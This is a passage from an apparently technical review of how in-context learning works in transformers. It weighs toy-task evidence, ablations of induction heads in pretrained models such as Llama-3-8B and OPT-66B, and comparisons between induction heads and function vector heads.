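Predictions about timing carry over less well from toy tasks to language. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), a model had to recall which items in a list were paired, and doubling the number of pairs made it take about 4.8 times as long to learn this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts. In language models, according to the formula Aoyama and colleagues fitted, doubling the context size makes induction heads form after about 30% more tokens but 35%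 fewer updates, because each update covers twice as many tokens. With a context of only 32 tokens, the heads were very weak or did not form.

The difference probably comes from which tokens are scored in training. If a toy task scores only the final answer, a longer prompt adds distractions but no training signal. A language model is trained to predict every token, and a longer text has more repeated phrases to learn from.

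### Regression by gradient descent

Induction is the natural solution to all of these tasks, since the answer depends on what followed an earlier match. But transformers can learn quite different algorithms when a task requires them.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear regression. Each prompt had its own hidden rule of the form $y = Wx$. The model saw ten examples of *x* and *y* and had to predict *y* for a new *x*. Copying is little use here, because the answer is usually a number that isn't in the prompt.

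One way to solve the task is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks: start with a guess for *W* and change it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from zero, one step with learning rate η gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

For example, the pairs (1, 3) and (−0.5, −1.5) follow the rule $y = 3x$. With a learning rate of 1.6, one gradient step gives a slope of exactly 3, so the prediction for an input of 0.8 is 2.4.

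Like attention, the formula compares the new input with each example and uses the results to weight the examples' outputs. von Oswald and colleagues prove that a single attention head without the softmax can carry out this gradient step exactly. When they trained such a layer on regression tasks, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, even on inputs outside the training range. Its weights also closely matched those they had derived by hand, apart from a difference in scale.

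Larger models matched ordinary gradient descent less closely. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and matched a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. The match to gradient descent was also worse with standard softmax attention and LayerNorm.

This algorithm has a lot in common with induction. In a two-layer model that received inputs and outputs as separate tokens, the first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens, and the second performed one gradient step. Induction also needs a first layer that links neighbours. The two methods can give the same answer if the items are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The comparison in the formula is then 1 for an identical item and 0 for any other, so the prediction is the matching item's output multiplied by a constant. Von Oswald and colleagues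 suggest that induction could be a special case of gradient descent.

They also propose a much broader hypothesis, that in-context learning in transformers trained to predict the next token works by gradient-based optimisation. If this were true of language models, in-context learning would be a form of the mesa-optimisation that worried some safety researchers. But the evidence comes from small transformers on simple, noise-free regression problems, and they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The exact equivalence with gradient descent requires attention without a softmax and examples that share a linear rule. Neither condition holds for an ordinary language model processing ordinary text. Even if a language model's answers resembled those of gradient descent, that would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a lookup sometimes gives the same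 answers.

### Working out which task it is

In abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals, a model has to infer the task from the examples and recall the answer from its weights, so neither copying nor regression is enough.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem. They created three tasks, each of which gave its own labels to the same 64 classes of item. A prompt showed four labelled items from one task and then a different item to label. The model could memorise all three sets of labels in training, but it needed the examples to tell which set applied. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned three circuits in turn:

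| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The query alone | 30–40% |
| The query and the labels in the prompt | About 75% |
| The query and the complete item-label pairs | 100% |

The middle circuit works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two items in a task share a label, and the query would be "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If another item in the prompt has the label "blue", the answer must be "red". The model doesn't need to know which item was blue. With *K* classes and four examples, this method should be right with probability

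$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{K-1}$$

The predicted figures are 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32, and models restricted to this circuit matched them almost exactly. The circuit also kept working when Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels within the prompt. They suggest that something similar explains why language models often do well with random labels.

The final circuit starts as induction does, with a first layer that joins each item to its label. In the second layer, an induction head picks out one matching item, while this circuit combines information from all the pairs to identify the task. The result then has to reach the part of the model that stores the labels. Function vector heads may do something similar in language models.

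Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 XL, using prompts with two labelled reviews. In early layers, the labels attended to their reviews, and in later layers, the end of the prompt attended to the labels. This pattern fits their circuit but also fits induction, because both link each example to its label and then attend to the labels. The attention pattern alone can't show what the model does with the information.

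### The argument from continuity

Toy tasks show what small transformers can learn, but the majority claim is about large language models. Olsson and colleagues try to close this gap with their sixth argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In small language models, induction heads produce most of the in-context learning.
2. Small and large models look alike on every measurement in the study.
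3. If large models used a different mechanism, it would probably show up somewhere in those measurements.
4. So induction heads probably produce most of the in-context learning in large models as well.

All the models with more than one layer, small and large, are strikingly similar in their phase change, token-loss difference, path of training and formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism could change between the small models and the large ones, and why no such change appears in any of the measurements. Still, they warn that large models often behave very differently from small ones.

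The main rival explanation is that other circuits made of several heads could form in the same phase change, and large models have more room for them. Olsson and colleagues also raise this objection to the evidence from timing. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads in which one could use the other's output. A 40-layer model with 12 heads per layer would have more than 112,000. Most of these pairs may do nothing useful together, but induction needs only a few of them.

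Toy studies give some support to the claim about small models. Transformers learned induction in several quite different tasks, and the clamping experiments help explain why it appears suddenly. But researchers chose those tasks so that a lookup would solve them. The evidence that induction heads dominate on real text still comes from removing them from small language models.

The toy results cast more doubt on the assumption that a different mechanism would show up in the measurements. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model two heads per layer instead of one, the separate jumps in accuracy merged into a smoother curve, although the circuits still changed abruptly. One head came to use the query alone, while the other learned something like the final circuit. A single performance curve can therefore hide several mechanisms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive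 Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that a three-layer transformer, one layer deeper than induction requires, can arrive at three different solutions when trained to predict from pairs of tokens in the prompt.

The circuits for regression and for identifying a task also make the rival explanation more concrete. Both begin by linking neighbouring tokens, as induction does. Once a language model has heads that do this, several kinds of circuit could start using them at about the same time. The prefix-matching score would show that induction heads had formed, but not how much the other circuits contributed. The token-loss difference would measure only the combined effect of induction heads and the other circuits.

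Small and large models also look alike only on the measurements that Olsson and colleagues chose. Larger models often gain more from worked examples and follow flipped labels better, and Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads matter more in them. Training can also affect small and large models differently. Reddy's small network kept its ability to learn from the prompt, whereas earlier work with a 12-layer transformer found that this ability can fade with long training. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise their training data, and acknowledges that their mechanisms may differ from the toy model's.

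*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three pretrained language models on the same artificial task, predicting synthetic sequences, with all their induction heads removed. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference in any of them. All three models thus relied mainly on induction heads, on a task well suited to them, but the largest also had some other way to use the context, unless the researchers' test missed some induction-like heads. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the continuity argument depends on there being no such change between small and large models, even a small one.

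## Removing induction heads from pretrained language models

Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their large models, so for those models the majority claim rested on timing and analogy. Other researchers have since removed heads from pretrained models with up to 66 billion parameters. Most measured few-shot accuracy or copying instead of the token-loss difference, so their results bear on a somewhat different claim.

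### Which heads a large model can do without

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, did not start from induction heads. They asked which of the 4,608 attention heads in OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, matter for 14 tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the heads one by one would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

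$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,A_h^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and *L* is the loss on the correct answer. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, so multiplying it by the output roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the output were set to zero. Because the score uses the absolute value, a head that raises the loss can score as highly as one that lowers it.

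Bansal and colleagues then removed heads in order, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Without worked examples, the model could lose only about 20% of its MLPs, and with examples, accuracy fell sharply after about 10% were removed.

The remaining 30% of heads number nearly 1,400, which is enough for many different mechanisms. These heads are also not specific to learning from examples. Bansal and colleagues count zero-shot prompts as in-context learning, and the important heads were much the same with and without examples. The rank correlation between the zero-shot and five-shot importance rankings was 0.37, close to the 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot.

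They looked for induction heads by measuring prefix matching and copying on random tokens. A small set of heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, did both. This set only partly overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks, which clustered in the middle layers. Removing the least important 20% of heads left most of the model's total prefix matching intact, so those heads did little of it. But the total fell steeply once more than 40% of heads were gone, well before accuracy did. The model could apparently lose much of its prefix matching without getting much worse at the tasks, although the few strongest induction heads may not have been removed until late.

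Bansal and colleagues conclude that induction heads are capable of sophisticated in-context learning, but that other heads are too. The overlap between induction heads and heads that help with tasks is weak evidence for even the first claim, because a head can match prefixes on random tokens and help with a reading task for unrelated reasons. They did not test the claim by removing the induction heads as a group.

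### Removing 1% of the heads

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from two open models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. The models were Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. In Llama, only about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

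Crosbie and Shutova removed each head by replacing its output with its average over 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because induction heads are spread unevenly through a model, and removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others, whatever the heads do.

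The first tasks used artificial patterns that a model could hardly have learned in training. In the repetition task, a repeating four-letter sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo", and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". In the two-label version, no example shares a word with the query in the same role. If the query is "mango shark", for instance, "mango monkey" can't be an example. The model therefore has to match on categories, which tests the fuzzy rule. A four-label version also mixes the categories, so a fruit can come before a profession.

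The results below are for ten examples, or 20 with four labels:

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
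| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Without examples, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The examples in the repetition task therefore raised Llama's accuracy by about 41 percentage points, and removing about ten induction heads eliminated 32 of those points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by five points. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages gave almost the same accuracy, 59.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of ablation. On this task, induction heads easily meet the criterion of accounting for more than half of the few-shot gain.

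Removing induction heads doesn't always eliminate most of the gain from in-context learning. In InternLM2, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 15 of the 38 points gained on repetition, and removing three times as many eliminated only one more. On two-label word pairs with ten examples, InternLM2 kept 39 of its 46 points without its top 69 heads. With five examples, it lost 15 of 27 points after the same removal, so additional examples can partly make up for missing induction heads. Either the remaining heads include weaker induction heads that can perform the task given enough examples, or the model has another way to learn from them.

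### Tasks in natural language

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven classification tasks in ordinary English. Here they measured the gain over zero-shot accuracy. Llama gained nothing from examples on one of the seven, a test of what pronouns refer to. The gains on the other six, in percentage points, follow from the accuracies that Crosbie and Shutova report:

| Llama-3-8B task | Gain from ten examples | Gain without top 1% | Gain without random 1% |
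|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ: is the text subjective? | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| WIC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS: is this hate speech? | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2: is the film review positive? | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

The paper reports these results as percentage changes, which can make small effects look large. The gain on SST-2 fell by 113%, but that was only 2.5 points, on a task where Llama scored 92.4% without any examples. SUBJ is the most persuasive case because the gain was large to begin with, and removing the induction heads eliminated 64% of it without changing zero-shot accuracy. The gains on WIC and RTE fell by less than half.

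Removing 3% of heads, chosen as induction heads, also eliminated most of the gain from examples on RTE, leaving 1.4 points. But removing 3% at random left only 3.4 points, partly because zero-shot accuracy rose slightly. On BoolQ, examples made the model worse once the induction heads were removed. The most important pattern for Crosbie and Shutova is that removing induction heads hurt ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on every Llama task except ETHOS. Removing random heads did not produce this pattern. This is good evidence that induction heads help the model use examples, since general damage should have affected both accuracies.

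ETHOS is a clear exception. Removing induction heads did not reduce the gain from examples, while removing random heads reduced it by a quarter. There were also exceptions with InternLM2, which gained nothing from examples on BoolQ or SST-2. On the pronoun task, removing 3% of its heads at random reduced the gain more than removing induction heads did.

A second experiment helps explain ETHOS. Crosbie and Shutova replaced the labels "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model could learn what they meant only from the examples. Llama now managed only three of the tasks at better than chance:

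| Llama-3-8B task with "Foo" and "Bar" | Intact | Without top 1% | Without random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 70.7% | 93.0% |
| ETHOS | 70.3% | 51.4% | 62.3% |
| SUBJ | 69.8% | 49.7% | 65.2% |

On the same hate-speech task, removing ten heads had no effect when the labels were "Yes" and "No" but reduced the model to guessing when they were "Foo" and "Bar". With "Yes" and "No", the examples may mostly show the model what kind of answer to give, since it can judge the comments using what it learned in training. Because "Foo" and "Bar" have no relevant meaning, the model has to look up in the examples which label goes with which kind of comment.

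This result does not fit well with the view of Yang and colleagues that induction heads mainly help a model identify the set of possible labels. Crosbie and Shutova's scoring compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that could no longer identify the set would not score lower for that reason. A fall to 50% means that the model could no longer pick the correct label of the two, an ability that Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to other heads. However, the two studies select heads differently, and the top 1% may include some that perform both functions.

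The effect of arbitrary labels also depended on the model. Without its top 1% of heads, InternLM2 lost 18 points on RTE but less than one point on SST-2, where Llama had lost 23.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head removes everything it does, not only induction. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a narrower experiment called attention knockout, which leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. The method works as follows:

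1. For each token in the prompt, find the earlier tokens of the same category. The categories are the types of word, such as fruit or furniture, as well as labels, colons and line breaks. In the letter tasks, which have no word categories, only labels, colons and line breaks count.
2. Find the tokens that came directly after those earlier tokens. Induction, in its fuzzy form, would attend to these.
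3. In the selected heads, set the attention scores for these positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The head then gives them no weight, and its other weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

In Llama, blocking the induction pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on repetition from 91.3% to 65.3%, nearly as large a drop as removing those heads, which reduced it to 59.7%. On two-label word pairs, blocking the pattern in 3% of heads reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 82.2%, a little over half the drop from removing them, which reduced it to 69.4%. The knockout is stronger evidence than the ablations because it ties the loss to what the heads attend to, which makes it harder to argue that they matter for some unrelated reason.

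In InternLM2, blocking the pattern usually did more damage than removing the heads. With the top 3% of heads, accuracy on repetition was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. Crosbie and Shutova interpret this as evidence that the heads depend on the pattern to work properly. A more mundane explanation is that blocking shifts a head's attention to other positions. If a head normally gives 80% of its attention to earlier labels, blocking them raises the other 20% to 100%, so the head writes five times as much from positions that normally get little attention. Replacing the head's output with an average would at least be neutral. Blocking the same number of other positions in the same heads would have been a useful control.

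The prompt ends with a colon, and every earlier colon came just before a label, so the knockout stops the selected heads from reading any of the labels from the final position. But the literal induction rule doesn't determine which label to copy, since both "Foo" and "Bar" have followed colons. Choosing the right one requires finding an earlier colon that belongs to a similar example. The induction head might make that comparison itself, or earlier components might recognise the pattern so that the induction head only has to retrieve the label. Blocking the labels would ruin the answer in both cases.

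Crosbie and Shutova offer some evidence that the heads match on categories. In one word-pair prompt, Llama's highest-scoring induction head attended from the final colon mainly to "Foo", the correct label. It also attended from the end of the word "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. These are individual examples, and Crosbie and Shutova note that the label pattern was not consistent across heads, though it was clearer in later layers.

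The researchers note that their experiments do not test whether induction heads are "the only computational process" behind in-context learning, and that disabling one part of a model could not show this even in principle. This limitation matters less for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, since that claim allows for other mechanisms. But supporting it requires measuring the share due to induction heads, which in these experiments ranges from nothing on ETHOS to more than three-quarters on letter repetition.

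### When the test is itself a copying task

Several other studies used tests that require little except induction. Bajaj and colleagues gave models ten examples, each a list of 14 letters followed by the same list again, and then a new list to reproduce. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task. Llama and Qwen did, and removing their induction heads impaired recall more than removing random heads. This confirms that, as expected, the heads behave in a large model as they are defined to, but it provides little evidence about in-context learning that isn't recitation.

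In another of their tests, the prompt was a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. With only its strongest induction head removed, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave a probability of 0.4% to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. With 100 induction heads removed, this fell to 0.02%. The relative drop is large, but even with nearly all its induction heads, the model hardly followed the induction rule when only a single word matched. Removing random heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some of them normally suppress copying.

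Some of the heads Bajaj and colleagues removed may also not have been induction heads. They report an average score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with little variation. Crosbie and Shutova, using a score meant to measure the same property, found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reached 0.3. If most heads did score about the same, ranking them by score would be a poor way to separate induction heads from the rest.

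Even for pure copying, the heads with the highest induction scores may be only part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) sorts heads into communities using only the model's weights, then removes a whole community at once. It measures how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens the second time the block appears. Five heads that passed the behavioural test for induction accounted for 60.8% of this improvement, while the community containing them accounted for virtually all of it. Removing any other member individually had almost no effect. Results were similar in six models, from GPT-2 small to a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the larger models, the community could include more than half of a layer's heads, so removing it is an imprecise test. Still, the finding suggests that removing only the top-scoring heads tends to underestimate the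 role of induction.

Redundancy of this kind probably explains most of the weak results in *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026), which removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models. The paper again tested how well the models completed copied sequences. It compared the damage with that from 24 randomly chosen heads and found a significant effect in only three models: OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Even in those models, removing the head lowered the copying score by only about 1% to 9%. The drop was larger in the smallest Pythia model, at 12%, but removing random heads also did so much damage there that the difference was not significant.

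Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP from the same layer, and reports that this often had an effect comparable to or larger than removing the head. Removing the head did more damage than removing the MLP in the three models with a significant effect, but less in the other five. These results suggest that attention heads may not be the whole mechanism, since a model may need MLPs to turn what a head copies into a prediction. But the comparison is uneven, because one MLP in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights as one head, and removing it could damage almost anything the model does.

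### From text to speech

Reading a sentence aloud is less like copying, because the prompt contains the answer in a different form. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of text and speech. The model represents speech as tokens that each stand for 25 milliseconds of sound. Each prompt contained one or more written sentences with their spoken versions, then a new written sentence for the model to speak. A separate system transcribed the model's speech so that the researchers could count the correct words.

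One example was enough to improve performance clearly, even when it shared no words with the new sentence. Pouw and colleagues then set the outputs of various groups of heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| 50 with the most prefix matching on speech tokens | Large drop |
| 50 with the most prefix matching on text tokens | Large drop |
| 25 found only in the speech group | Similarly large drop |
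| 25 found only in the text group | Smaller drop |
| 50 chosen at random from the remaining heads | Small drop |
| 50 with the most attention to other, non-matching tokens | Slight improvement |

Pouw and colleagues conclude that removing the top induction heads eliminates the model's in-context learning. That is a strong conclusion, because the heads that mattered most were specialised for speech and the model had to produce speech in every test. If removing them simply made the model worse at generating speech, the transcripts would contain fewer correct words whether or not it had learned from the example. To test for this, the ablations needed the zero-shot comparison that Crosbie and Shutova made. Pouw and colleagues also chose the heads by their attention on prompts like those in the test, though scores on random tokens gave a similar pattern.

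Examples helped more when they shared words with the new sentence, but not when they had words of similar meaning. Pouw and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that features of the examples help when they create more opportunities for prefix matching. This seems closer to literal induction than to fuzzy induction. But a word's meaning rarely helps predict its pronunciation, so matching on meaning would be of little use in this task.

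### Labels to copy and heads chosen by attention

Crosbie and Shutova's experiments remain the best evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks in large models, but all of their tasks required choosing between labels. They balanced the examples across classes, so with ten examples and two labels, the correct answer appeared in the prompt five times. The model still had to work out which label applied, and the word-pair task shows that this can require more than matching identical words. But it never had to produce an answer that was absent from the prompt, as most abstractive tasks require. The results therefore apply to tasks where a head can supply the answer by copying the right token, and such tasks favour induction heads.

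The method of choosing heads adds another uncertainty. Crosbie and Shutova selected them by prefix matching alone, arguing that many less relevant heads also copy, as Bansal and colleagues had found. That is a good reason not to rely on copying scores alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their deeper models that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and InternLM2-20B has 48, so the top 1% of heads by prefix matching could include similar ones.

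The selected heads could also include function vector heads, which *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found to matter more than induction heads for few-shot performance on 19 tasks.

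## Separating induction heads from function vector heads

A function vector head writes a representation of the task instead of copying a token from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models and concluded that function vector heads drive most few-shot learning. This seriously challenges the majority claim for worked examples, but the conclusion depends on how they separated the heads and which tasks they used.

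### How to find a function vector

Two groups independently proposed that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a single vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a model often behaves as if its only inputs were the query and one "task vector" computed from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced such vectors to particular attention heads.

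Suppose a prompt contains "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" and ends with "Egypt:", so that the right answer is "Cairo". The method scores a head as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for the same task, each with different countries, and average the head's output at the final position. Details about particular countries largely cancel out, while anything common to the task remains.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, for instance to "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo", and record the probability of "Cairo".
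3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of "Cairo".

In symbols, the score of head *h* on one prompt is

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P\left(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde{p}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, *y* is the correct answer, $a_h$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is its average over ordinary prompts for task *t*. If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 8% to 13%, the score is 0.05. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and take the heads with the highest averages as a set $\mathcal{A}$. Adding up these heads' average outputs gives the function vector for the task:

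$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. Todd and colleagues also combined some function vectors into new ones, such as a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list.

The average output comes from prompts about many countries, so it can't single out Cairo. It can only influence what the rest of the model does with "Egypt". Literal induction supplies a specific token from the prompt. An induction head might still get a small function vector score, because if it usually copies capitals in these prompts, its average output could make capitals in general more probable. But the shuffled prompt already contains capitals, which should limit the gain.

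Yin and Steinhardt tested function vectors on 40 tasks. In every model except Pythia-2.8B, adding the vector a third of the way through the model restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. The highest score of any single head was about 0.12 in Pythia-1B and below 0.02 in Llama 2, so a function vector combines many small effects.

### Separate sets, related scores

The 12 models were seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt measured each head's induction score on 50 random tokens repeated once, and its function vector score on natural-language tasks. In each model, they treated the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function vector heads, respectively.

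The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models, and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20 heads (2%), so a 5% to 15% overlap is one to three heads, compared with an average of 0.4 for two random sets of that size. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest models, because 2% of Pythia-70M's 48 heads is a single head.

Induction scores and function vector scores are nevertheless related. In most models, the function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads were at a similar percentile for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would rank between about 50th and 100th for induction, above most heads but not among the best.

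Yin and Steinhardt also report that function vector heads lie in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, which would be consistent with more abstract processing. The evidence for this difference in depth is weak. In their appendix, it has a p-value of 0.02 in Pythia-160M and 0.05 in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. It is not significant in any of the larger models, and in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 the induction heads are slightly deeper.

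### Removing one kind while sparing the other

To see which heads matter, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts each. These tasks were separate from the 26 they used to choose function vector heads.

The first ablations removed heads by score alone. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed, which could be because the two groups increasingly overlapped.

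They therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next-best induction head instead. When removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. The two measures of in-context learning then gave opposite answers:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
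| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | Falls about as little as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more than when function vector heads are removed, in models from about 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially, and the gap between the two kinds widens with model size | Falls less, but the gap between the two kinds narrows with model size |

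The few-shot result held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another head. They conclude that the damage from removing induction heads in the first experiment came mostly from induction heads that were also function vector heads.

The trend with model size depends mainly on the larger models. In Pythia-70M, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, but the intact model answered fewer than 15% of queries correctly, so ablation could not lower its accuracy much.

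Removing induction heads does more damage to the token-loss difference than removing function vector heads, but this doesn't show that induction heads account for more than half of the score. The narrowing gap between the two effects also casts doubt on that claim, which is most uncertain in large models. In the smallest models, though, removing either kind of head had no more effect on the token-loss difference than removing random heads.

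Some of the damage was also too large to be explained by lost in-context learning alone. In Llama 2, at least one set of removals pushed the token-loss difference down to about −2 nats. A model that gained nothing from context after the 50th token would score about zero. At −2, predictions were far worse later in the text, so the removal must have broken something else.

### How the damage changes with position

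A replication from October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, helps explain why the two measures disagree. Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained ordinary models of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and two types of model that reuse layers. A depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four, and the copies then train separately. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers more than once.

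They removed heads from all three types at the largest size, using the same exclusion rule. In each, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. They then removed 9% of the heads, about 50, and measured how much the loss rose at each position in a 4,096-token text:

- Without the function vector heads, the loss was already noticeably higher early in the text, and the increase then levelled off.
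- Without the induction heads, the increase was smaller at first but grew with position.

The token-loss difference largely cancels any damage that is the same at the 50th and 500th tokens. In an invented example, if removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at the 50th token and 0.32 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.02. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 and 0.20 nats, the difference falls by 0.15, even though the loss is lower at both positions than it is without function vector heads. Induction heads thus score well on this measure because their contribution grows over the text, even if it is smaller overall. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function vector heads remained more important for predicting later tokens. In the depth-grown and looped models, induction heads eventually overtook them.

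It's unclear how to interpret the early damage from removing function vector heads. These heads may help the model identify the kind of text from its first few dozen tokens, which would be in-context learning that the token-loss difference doesn't capture. Or removing them may damage predictions in a way that has little to do with context, in which case the measure correctly excludes that damage.

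The two measures also diverged during training. In all of Kapl and colleagues' models, few-shot performance improved while the token-loss difference declined, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

The balance between the two kinds of head depends on how a model is built as well as on its size. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, the depth-grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary model. Duplicating layers also duplicates the induction heads in them. The depth-grown model's 12 strongest induction heads came from only four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 came from just two of those four.

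This model ended training with higher induction scores and lower function vector scores than the ordinary model, yet it did better on the few-shot tasks. So higher function vector scores don't necessarily mean better few-shot learning, although removing function vector heads still did more damage than removing induction heads. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

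Kapl and colleagues also compared the three types on smaller tasks. Depth-grown and looped models were better than ordinary models at predicting strings from artificial languages they had not seen in training. On an image-labelling task that models could solve either from the prompt or by memorising fixed labels, both kept more of their ability to use the prompt than an ordinary model with 12 layers, and memorised less. These results are consistent with greater reliance on induction, but the experiments measured only behaviour and didn't remove any heads.

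### How function vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head across eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads emerged around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear, so function vector heads can't easily explain the start of that rise unless they were already useful before their scores became noticeable. They better explain the gradual improvement that follows.

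Many of the heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. For example, head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B first became a strong induction head, and then its induction score fell as its function vector score rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

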